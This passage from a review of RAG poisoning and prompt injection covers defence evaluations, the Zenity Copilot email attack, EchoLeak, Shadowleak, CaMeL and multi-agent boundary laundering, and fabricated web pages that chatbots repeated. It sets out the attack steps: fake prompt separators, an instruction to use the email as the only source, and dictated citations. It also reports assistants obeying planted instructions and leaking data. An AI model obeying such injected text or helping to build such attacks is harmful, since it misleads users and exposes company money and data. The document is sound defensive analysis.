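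On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues report 71% accuracy without an attack, against 69% for ordinary RAG, and certified correct answers for 38% of questions. Their experiments mostly allow one planted passage among ten. They regard this as realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is less certain on a forum where anyone can post five times. They also say no method relying on the passages alone can give reliable answers once planted passages outnumber the useful ones. When a system retrieves only five passages, the useful ones are unlikely to outnumber the planted ones by much, since most NQ questions in an earlier count had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five.

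Zhou and colleagues tested both defences with PoisonedRAG's passages on NQ, using Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved passages. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Planted passages among the five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
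| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

RobustRAG's performance declines steadily as planted passages make up a larger share of the vote. TrustRAG's clustering performs poorly against one planted passage but much better against two, because a lone passage has no near-copies to cluster with. TrustRAG's developers made this comparison, and RobustRAG was not designed for the cases in the table's lower rows.

RobustRAG also took more than 11 times as long as ordinary RAG in the same study. Without an attack, its accuracy was 61% on NQ and 54% on HotpotQA, compared with 71% on both for the undefended system. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, and a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine them.

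### Clues in the test passages

PoisonedRAG's passages begin with a copy of the question, so a filter can detect them without learning anything about false claims. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences to see how many had this problem.

They verified that eight evaluations used planted passages containing the question verbatim. TrustRAG's was one of these. Its paper describes the passages as having no question in them, but the released attack code has no setting that removes it. Five more evaluations removed that clue but added another, either by repeating a text fragment up to ten times or by using passages of an unusual length. In the evaluation of a detector called D-SCAN, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and every clean one had exactly 100, so word count alone separated them almost perfectly. Two evaluations had neither kind of clue. For the remaining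 six, including those of FilterRAG and RevPRAG, the published material was not enough to determine whether the passages contained such clues.

To measure the effect of including the question in a passage, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's NQ passages and changed nothing else. They also tested a deliberately crude detector that does little more than check whether a passage contains the question.

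| Filter | Planted passages missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | Clean passages wrongly removed (included / deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender, another clustering filter | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| Check for the copied question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |

With the question included, the crude detector beats RAGuard on both counts. Without the question, RAGuard misses three in four planted passages. The clustering filters do much better because they detect passages that are similar to one another, and PoisonedRAG's five texts per question still are. But that similarity also comes from how the attack builds its passages, and an attack with one text per question doesn't have it.

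A filter can also remove the planted passages and leave the model with nothing to answer from, which a removal rate doesn't show. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on the retriever's top five passages. When the planted passages included the copied question, they took all five places for 86 of 100 questions. The filter left an empty context for 84 questions, because it removed the planted passages and none of the five were clean.

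Passage length also affects detection. In the medical index, the planted passages were shorter than almost all the clean ones. Padding them to normal length with shuffled words raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering from 0% to 82.7%. After the same padding, a filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained themselves still had a high AUROC, 0.953. AUROC is the chance that a filter rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 would mean guessing. Yet at the threshold it actually used, the filter missed 98.6% of planted passages. AUROC alone would not have revealed this failure, because the padding lowered the planted passages' suspicion scores enough to bring them under the threshold but left most of them above the clean ones. With a new threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean passages, the filter would have missed 32% of planted ones.

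The audit has several limits, most of which the paper states. It used 40 evaluation questions per index, one retriever and no reranker, with indexes of 21,000 to 34,000 passages, whereas other studies use millions. For three of the four indexes, the researchers generated the planted passages from templates. They found no released code for RAGuard, so its figures come from their reimplementation, and Cheng and colleagues' version may behave differently. They also corrected an earlier draft that had implemented DRS wrongly, causing it to block most clean text. Verbatim questions and unusual lengths predicted which indexes would produce near-perfect scores, but gave the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of index, attack and defence. The paper makes no claim for its own filter, because an attacker who knew about it got 97.7% of planted passages past it.

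### When nearly every passage is clean

Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate (the share of clean passages that a filter wrongly removes) at the threshold used. If one passage in 10,000 is planted in an index of a million, a filter that catches 95% of planted passages and has a false-positive rate of 5% would remove 95 planted passages and about 50,000 clean ones.

| | Planted | Clean | Total |
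|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Kept | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one removal in 527 is correct. Staff who check each removed passage before deleting it would have to read more than 50,000 passages to find 95 planted ones. For half of the removals to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one clean passage in 10,500. Showing that a filter is that accurate takes a lot of clean text, since even zero errors in 30,000 clean passages would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly 0.01%. Most of the thresholds in Kumar and Sahaym's tests were based on at most 200 clean passages.

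The proportion of planted text is different for a filter that runs when a user asks a question. All five passages retrieved for a target question may be planted. No passages are planted for other questions, so the filter can only remove good text. At a 5% false-positive rate, about 23% of these questions lose at least one of their five passages, assuming independent errors. Another passage will often contain the same information, but the filter might remove the returns policy when a customer asks about laptops.

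A rate of 5% is lower than the averages Kumar and Sahaym measured across the four indexes, which were 9.8% for RAGuard and 24.4% for TrustRAG's clustering. The clustering removed two thirds of the clean passages retrieved from a financial index. These rates come from questions under attack, so a clustering filter may behave differently on ordinary ones.

### Comparing the same questions with and without a defence

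A defence can also change answers that the attack would have left alone. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, answered each question under four conditions: with clean and with poisoned retrieval, in each case with and without the defence. Let P be the share of questions for which the defence prevents the attacker's answer under poisoned retrieval, and J the share for which it introduces that answer where the undefended system had not given it. The net reduction is

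N = P − J.

A report that counts only prevented attacks gives P and leaves out J.

The test used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ, PoisonedRAG's passages, five retrieved passages per question and Llama-3-8B as the model. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 60 answers contained the attacker's answer when no defense was used. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these but introduced 20 others, so the total was still 60.

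This count used string matching, the same rule as in the PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG experiments. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed cases, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had named the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. Endorsements fell from 35 of 100 responses without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG. TrustRAG makes the model weigh conflicting claims, which probably leads it to mention rejected claims more often, so string matching is biased against it.

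The scoring method can reverse the ranking of defences. On NQ with one planted passage, a keyword vote adapted from RobustRAG let through 42 target answers and TrustRAG let through 46 when scored by string matching, but the figures were 20 and 7 when scored by judged endorsement. Adding a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt did badly on both measures. It increased judged endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ.

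The judge is not fully reliable either. Dahal and Xiong labelled 95 responses themselves. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 of these, matching their labels on 64, and marked the other 26 as uncertain. It was also uncertain about the correctness of 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers to clean HotpotQA questions, so the study doesn't show how much TrustRAG reduces usefulness. Zhou and colleagues had reported that TrustRAG was at least as accurate as ordinary RAG on clean questions.

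The number of planted passages matters even more for detectors based on retrieval scores. One such detector makes the system refuse to answer if the gap between the retrieved passages' scores is unusually large. On HotpotQA, it intercepted 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five. In the earlier example, a lone planted post scored 0.88 and the best clean passage 0.74, which is a large gap. Five planted posts scored between 0.84 and 0.88, too close together to trigger the detector. When Dahal and Xiong replaced Llama with Mistral-7B, interceptions also collapsed, from 78 of 80 to 0 of 100. An attacker who posts five texts instead of one therefore gets past this detector without knowing that it exists. TrustRAG's clustering has the opposite weakness, so a test with a single fixed number of planted passages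 can make either defence look excellent.

Catching most of the planted passages may not be enough to stop an attack. In all 96 successful attacks with five planted passages on HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong found at least one passage that still produced the target answer when they removed the other four.

The tested versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG were adapted to fit a common test system and don't reproduce the originals exactly. The results are also considerably uncertain because each setting had only 100 questions. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG produced no net reduction in target answers, with a 95% interval from 12 more to 13 fewer.

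### What a sound evaluation must report

To judge a filter from a paper, an operator first needs the full planted passages as the attacker would insert them, including any copied question. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting how often the question appears verbatim and how the passages compare in length with the clean text. They also recommend at least two further tests, each removing one of these clues from the passages. The edited passages must still reach the top-k and contain the false claim. Otherwise, the edit has weakened the attack as well as the filter.

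The paper should then report the miss rate and the false-positive rate at its proposed threshold, and how many clean passages that threshold is based on. It should compare filters at the same false-positive rate, because a filter that removes most clean passages can easily have a miss rate of zero. The operator can combine the two rates with a guess about how common planted passages are, as in the calculation above. The results should also cover different numbers of planted passages, from one up to the number retrieved, because some defences fail when there are few and others when there are many.

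The four conditions that Dahal and Xiong used are the most informative for testing final answers. A paper testing a defense should count endorsed false answers, correct answers and refusals separately, for both clean and poisoned questions, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. If a language model judges the answers, people should check a sample of its judgments, and the paper should report the uncertain cases.

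Studies of RAG protection often report results without error margins. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 such studies in *Protection Is Not One Event*, including work on privacy and copyright as well as poisoning, and had high concern about how 61% of them treated uncertainty. The studies in that group typically gave single figures without confidence intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests.

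The attacker in the test should know about the defence and try to get around it. Poisoning research does better at this than most of the field. Liu and colleagues had little concern about this kind of testing in 51% of studies in the group covering poisoning and prompt injection, compared with 41% overall. Defences can fail badly in such tests. In one study, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG got up to about 96% of its texts past a document detector. RobustRAG's certificates don't depend on choosing a strong enough attack because they cover every possible text, though only up to the stated number of planted passages.

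Defences are rarely tested independently. Liu and colleagues found that 92% of the 118 studies reported improved protection, and that the people who designed a defence almost always tested it themselves, against attacks they had implemented. Only one study gave Liu and colleagues little concern about this.

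## A false document inside an email: payment details in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The attacks described so far used test indexes that researchers had filled themselves. In August 2024 the security company Zenity demonstrated one on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's documents, emails and chat messages. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the work at the Black Hat security conference, according to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*. In the demonstration, the attacker only has to send an employee an email. When the employee needs to pay a supplier and asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details, Copilot returns the attacker's details, with a reference that makes them look reliable.

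### From the email to the false answer

MITRE ATLAS records the demonstration as case study AML.CS0026 and divides it into 14 steps. It classifies the case as an exercise, so the last step describes what would happen if a real victim paid.

| Step | What happened | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers found that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even unopened ones | T0064 Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
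| 2 | They used Copilot themselves while developing the attack | T0047 AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| 3 | By probing it, they found the marks that separate the parts of its prompt | T0069.000 Special Character Sets |
| 4 | They found the names of its search function and of the object that holds an email | T0069.001 System Instruction Keywords |
| 5 | They wrote text to match a question about the supplier's bank details | T0066 Retrieval Content Crafting |
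| 6 | They wrote instructions that got past Copilot's own, by trial and error on a separate instance | T0065 LLM Prompt Crafting |
| 7 | They emailed both to an employee | T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| 8 | They disguised the malicious part so the recipient would not notice it | T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| 9 | The email sat in the index until a question matched it | T0070 RAG Poisoning |
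| 10 | The employee asked, and the model took part of the email for an extract from a real document | T0071 False RAG Entry Injection |
| 11 | The model followed the instructions in the email | T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection |
| 12 | It ignored everything else the search had returned | T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 13 | It cited its source in the way the email dictated | T0067.000 Citations |
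| 14 | If the employee pays, the money goes to the attacker | T0048.000 Financial Harm |

The retrieval text is built like a PoisonedRAG passage, with the expected question first and the false answer after it. But Zenity's email also contained an instruction to use it as the only source, so it did not have to outnumber the clean results. The company's genuine supplier record could have been among those results without affecting the answer.

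In the slides for his talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury (2024) says that an attacker needs a way in, a way to control the model's instructions, and a way to get data out or cause other harm. Email provides a way in, as do Teams messages, which people in other organisations can send. The slides show that Copilot did not distinguish external senders from internal ones. Microsoft had done more to block the ways out. For example, Microsoft limited Copilot's web access to Bing searches, and Copilot was not supposed to show web addresses or images. These restrictions don't help in the payment case because Copilot sends nothing to the attacker. The employee makes the transfer through the company's usual payment system.

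Bargury likens the result to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on a victim's computer. The comparison is a bit strong, since no outside program runs and the attacker is limited to what Copilot can do on the employee's behalf. The attacker must also guess roughly what the employee will ask, which is easier for common requests such as a summary of recent emails. For a payment, it would help to know a supplier's name. The attack worked on the 2024 product, but ATLAS gives no number of attempts, so we can't tell from this case how reliable it was.

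The false reference matters because employees may have little else to judge the answer by. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains that references show users what data an answer is based on and where it came from. According to Bargury's slides, the details behind a reference go to the application on the user's screen. The model doesn't receive them and only writes a numbered marker. Planted text that dictates the marker can therefore influence which source the user sees next to the answer. An accurate reference to a stranger's email might have exposed the attack if the employee had looked at it, though Bargury sarcastically suggests that people rarely do.

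### A document that exists only in the prompt

Step 10 works because the separators between search results in the prompt are only text. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* compares them with the separators in SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a character that ends a piece of data early, and the database runs the rest of the input as a command. In false RAG entry injection, the attacker puts an imitation separator in the body of an email, and the model treats what follows as a new search result.

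Suppose an accountant at the retailer from the earlier examples asks for its laptop supplier's bank details, and the search returns two records.

| What the index contains | What the model appears to receive |
|---|---|
| Email from an outside sender | Email from an outside sender |
| No such record | "Supplier payment details", by the head of accounts, dated last week |
| Supplier list, by the accounts department | Supplier list, by the accounts department |

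The middle document exists only as text in the email, and its recent date may lead the model to use it instead of the genuine list. ATLAS says only that attackers may be able to manipulate the title, author and date. For the Copilot demonstration, it documents a simpler method, a label that made the planted text look like an extract from a real document.

According to MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, the technique bypasses data monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting the false document directly. A tool that checks who created or last changed each file will find one ordinary email and nothing from the head of accounts. An administrator who sees the false title in an answer won't find a document with that name in the index. The administrator has to find and remove the email that contains the text, along with any replies or forwarded copies that quote it.

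MITRE's wording is probably too broad for tools that read the full text of incoming messages. Such a tool could look for imitations of the system's own separators, which a supplier would have little reason to put in an email. But it would need to recognize every form the model might treat as a separator, which is harder than matching one exact string.

### EchoLeak: private data instead of a false answer

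In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a retrieved email could also make Copilot disclose company data. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attack worked. An outsider emailed an employee instructions to fetch other data that the employee could access. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, and encoded the data in a request that the attacker could observe.

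Both attacks start with an unsolicited email and depend on the model following instructions in it. In the payment case, the attacker supplies information and a person has to act on it. In EchoLeak, the attacker extracts information, and the victim does not have to believe or click anything. Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both described it as exploitable over a network without privileges or user action. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the flaw, presents it as the first real-world "zero-click" attack on an AI product. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on a real product. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

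*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that exposed data only if the user clicked a link. A phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and write it into the link in characters the user couldn't see. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

A similar attack, Shadowleak, also from 2025, affected OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email contained instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August, about two months after it was reported.

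Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in the hosted service. For the payment case, ATLAS records only a general statement from Microsoft that it was investigating and continuously improving its systems. PaymentsJournal's *Microsoft's AI Assistant Can Be Exploited by Cybercriminals*, citing *Wired*, adds that the company appreciated Bargury's findings and would work with him on them. Neither account mentions a change to the product, so it is unclear whether the same email would still work.

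The difference may lie in what the developer could fix. A data leak needs an exit, such as a link or an automatic request, and the developer can close that exit even if the model still follows planted instructions. A false bank account reaches the employee through Copilot's ordinary answer, which the developer cannot remove. Closing one exit also leaves others open. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another method for getting data out of Copilot, with one click, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026. Fixes aimed at particular prompts have the same weakness. After Zenity extracted customer records from an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Microsoft quickly fixed the issue and Zenity's prompts stopped working, but according to ATLAS, other prompts may still work.

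### Marking retrieved text and checking citations

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several defences that try to make the model treat retrieved text as material to read and never as instructions. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. DataFilter uses a second model to remove malicious instructions before the main model reads the text. Other developers train the main model to give retrieved instructions less authority. These defences are fairly easy to add to an existing system, but Peters-Gill and colleagues note that they generally rely on learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee.

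An attacker who has found fixed marks by probing, as Zenity did, can copy them into an email. If the system generated a new random mark for each request, an attacker could not know it in advance and should find it harder to imitate a separate document. However, the model could still follow an instruction that it had correctly identified as part of an email.

Marking also doesn't remove the attacker's account number, which the model may repeat even if it ignores every instruction in the email. If the model does ignore them, the attacker can no longer suppress the genuine supplier list, so the real details are more likely to appear. But if the index has no genuine record for that supplier, the attacker's number is the only one available.

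Software outside the model can check the citation by looking up the cited record, confirming that the account number appears there, and showing the employee the stored author and date. ATLAS lists three ways an attacker can manipulate a citation: getting the model to cite the wrong source, make one up, or correctly cite a source the attacker supplied. The lookup should catch the first two, because the cited record will either lack the number or not exist. The third passes the check because the cited source is the attacker's email, which contains the number.

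The software therefore needs a rule about which sources the assistant may use for payment details. The retailer could accept account numbers only from its supplier database and have the assistant refuse to take them from emails. It would lose the convenience of finding them in a recent invoice or message, which seems a small loss. But a company that applied the same rule to every question would lose much of the reason for searching email.

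### Confirming the payment outside the assistant

An employee can also verify new bank details with the supplier before paying. This works whether the false details came from an injection, a false document or an ordinary fraudulent invoice. But the employee must confirm them through a channel the attacker doesn't control, which may rule out email.

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a security vendor's test in which the attackers had already taken over a chief executive's mailbox. They asked Copilot about recent financial activity and found a transfer of $247,500 awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted a message in the executive's style, asking the finance team to change the account that would receive the money. IDM's news report on the test, *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, adds that the attackers set up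 forwarding rules that intercepted the confirmation messages, so a finance officer who replied to check the change would have been writing to the attackers.

This attack differs from Zenity's because it starts with a stolen account and needs no planted text. It still shows why the accountant should phone the supplier, using a number from the contract or an earlier verified record. A number supplied by the assistant isn't safe to use, because whoever planted the bank details could have planted a phone number too. Requiring a call only when bank details are new or have changed would limit the extra work.

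### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what planted instructions can do when they get past the model. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an assistant between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads the retrieved content. The quarantined model reads that content but cannot use tools such as search or email.

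In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short Python program. For the accountant's question, the program might search for the supplier's bank details, have the quarantined model extract an account number from the results, and display it. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Retrieved text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch that the privileged model didn't write. An instruction in the email to forward the inbox to an outside address has no effect, because the program contains no step that sends email.

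Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, but it does not protect the account number. The quarantined model still reads the planted email and may return the attacker's number, which the program then displays as planned. CaMeL's second layer is a set of security policies that the interpreter checks before each tool call. A policy could block a payment unless the account number came from the supplier database. If the employee makes the payment in another system, the policy would have to apply when the program displays the number, perhaps by adding a warning that it came from an outside email.

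CaMeL seems better suited to defending against EchoLeak. A policy can forbid sending anything derived from private data to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it, regardless of how the quarantined model was manipulated. The developer would have to treat every way data can leave the system as a tool, including the automatic loading of an image in an answer.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools, while performing the tasks about as well as an unprotected system. The design rules out some useful behaviour. For example, an employee could not ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, because the privileged model has to choose the actions without reading the email.

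In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the protection still holds when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to message a colleague, Julie, on Slack with a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetches the applicants' details, and a notification agent sends the message. All three agents use CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both models. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

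The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the request as trusted input from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also argue formally that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if one of the hierarchy's tools returns untrusted content.

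Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents send each other instructions and data separately. The notification agent's privileged model receives the instruction to send Julie a summary but can't read the summary itself. On MultiAgentDojo, the team's extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average, however, and the applicant example suggests that an attacker who knew about the gap could do better. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest of the five models they tested and generally larger for weaker ones.

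The CaMeL agents ran without security policies, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. The figures therefore measure whether planted text can make agents take unplanned actions, not how often a policy would stop a false account number or how many legitimate payments it would hold up.

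## Fabricated web pages that search-connected chatbots repeated

An attacker can target a chatbot with web search by publishing a page that the search engine returns for a user's question, without knowing the user's email address. A BBC reporter and a Swedish researcher have each tried this with something they made up. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year, many of them false, and researchers disagree about how much of this material reaches chatbot users.

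### An invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place, and filled the other places with invented journalists and real ones who had agreed to be included. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

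In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a second page, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for the topic during the interview, and the AI Overview described two of the officers he had invented. Germain doesn't say how many prompts he tried for either page, so his test shows that the trick can work but not how often it does.

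Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then published a rival ranking with herself on top, but it failed. Germain attributes this to the several pages that already repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. The publicity also made a correction available to chatbots. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes an answer from xAI's Grok that still calls Germain the reigning champion but explains that he wrote a deliberately fake article. The hula-hoop page, which had received less attention, was still fooling Google after the BBC story came out.

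### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who look at screens too much. She mentioned it in blog posts and wrote two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists the clues she left. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university is in a city that doesn't exist, the methods section states that the entire paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

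Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania by April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Futurism also names Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity. How easily the name came up depended on the question. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned her screen time. She doesn't report how many prompts she tried.

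According to the newsletter aicentral, researchers later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. The preprint server has also removed both preprints. ChatGPT still gave inconsistent answers in 2026, calling the disease probably made up and then, a few days later, real.

### Why unusual questions are easiest to capture

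A planted page has to outrank other pages to reach the top-k results. No other pages covered the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, and search interest in the topic was a flat line, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out. Almost any page on the subject would have come first. The model had no second source to compare with the planted page, and its training data contained nothing about the newly invented contest.

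Researchers call such a gap a data void, a topic with little or no reliable material. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42% when they used an established website or submitted a new one to search engines by hand. Sceptical questions lowered the rate only slightly.

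"Appeared" includes answers that only listed the page as a link (1.4%) and answers that warned about it. The chatbots attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, so about 22% of all answers passed on planted content without a warning, which is still a lot for a single page.

Attackers can create a void by inventing a name. Breaking news also creates voids, because people start searching before reliable reports exist. Old terms that reputable writers have dropped and loaded phrasings that they avoid can serve the same purpose. In each case, the attack still depends on someone searching for the term or event. Guerra and colleagues assume that the attacker has already prompted people to search, for example by praising a made-up supplement in a parents' forum and urging others to look it up. Their rates apply only to people who then search for that name, not to a parent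 who asks which supplements are safe for children.

Attackers can also target popular topics, but with a different method. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report. On subjects such as restaurants or antivirus software, the agents kept retrieving the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia pages, whatever the exact question. An attacker can add a sentence to one of those pages and benefit from its search ranking. When simulated searches returned the altered text, 13 added words got the attacker's product or business into 38% to 51% of reports. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

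### The Pravda network: a third of answers or a twentieth

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably publishing for AI models, a tactic it named LLM grooming.

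NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) responded in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* with a figure of 5% from their own test. The NewsGuard details below come from the full text in the AI Incident Database.

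| | NewsGuard, published March 2025 | Academic reply, tested April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok) |
| Topics | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | 5 of NewsGuard's claims, 5 other obscure ones, 3 well-known ones |
| Wording | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim is true, one third trying to produce misinformation | All yes-or-no questions |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
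| Failures | 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The question presupposes a ban that never happened, on an app that was never available in Ukraine, and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for it. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which makes "no" an easy answer. Another third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user who wants false material, sometimes with instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Complying with such a prompt is a real weakness, but it doesn't mislead a person who wanted the truth. NewsGuard did not break down its results by prompt style. Each style produced 150 answers, so in principle nearly all of the 151 failures could have come from the malicious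 prompts, or from the neutral ones.

The choice of topics affected the links most. The three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced 96 answers, none of which linked to Pravda. All 34 links came from the ten obscure questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. But the three easier questions can't explain the whole gap in false answers. Even if all 21 failures had been on NewsGuard's own five claims, the failure rate for those would have been 13%. The rest of the gap must come from wording, scoring, the selection of chatbots or changes between the two tests. NewsGuard's widely cited report had debunked several of the claims online by April, which may have helped the chatbots. In an informal retest that UTS (2025), an Australian university, published that November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected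 two of the claims and linked to fact-checkers.

Averages also hide large differences between products. In the academic test, ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda, Grok did so six times, and Copilot did so 28 times. Copilot's links all came in its 80 answers to the ten obscure questions, a rate of 35%. Most of these answers didn't endorse the claim. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so they are weaker evidence than the total suggests.

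Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain the results. This explanation fits the links well but the false answers less well, because only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. Its answers may have come from other websites, training or guesswork, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out hallucination.

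Voids and manipulation can also occur together, since an attacker can fill a void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids even without targeting them. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, likewise sees no contradiction between the two findings.

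### Live search or training

Germain's claim reached the chatbots within a day, far too soon for retraining, so it must have come through live search, although the title of Schneier's post suggests otherwise. At least some of NewsGuard's results must also have come through live search, because one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 in an audit published on 6 March. It is less clear how bixonimania reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how text passes through Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, but the chatbots could also search the web, and her account does not separate the two routes. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped to distinguish them.

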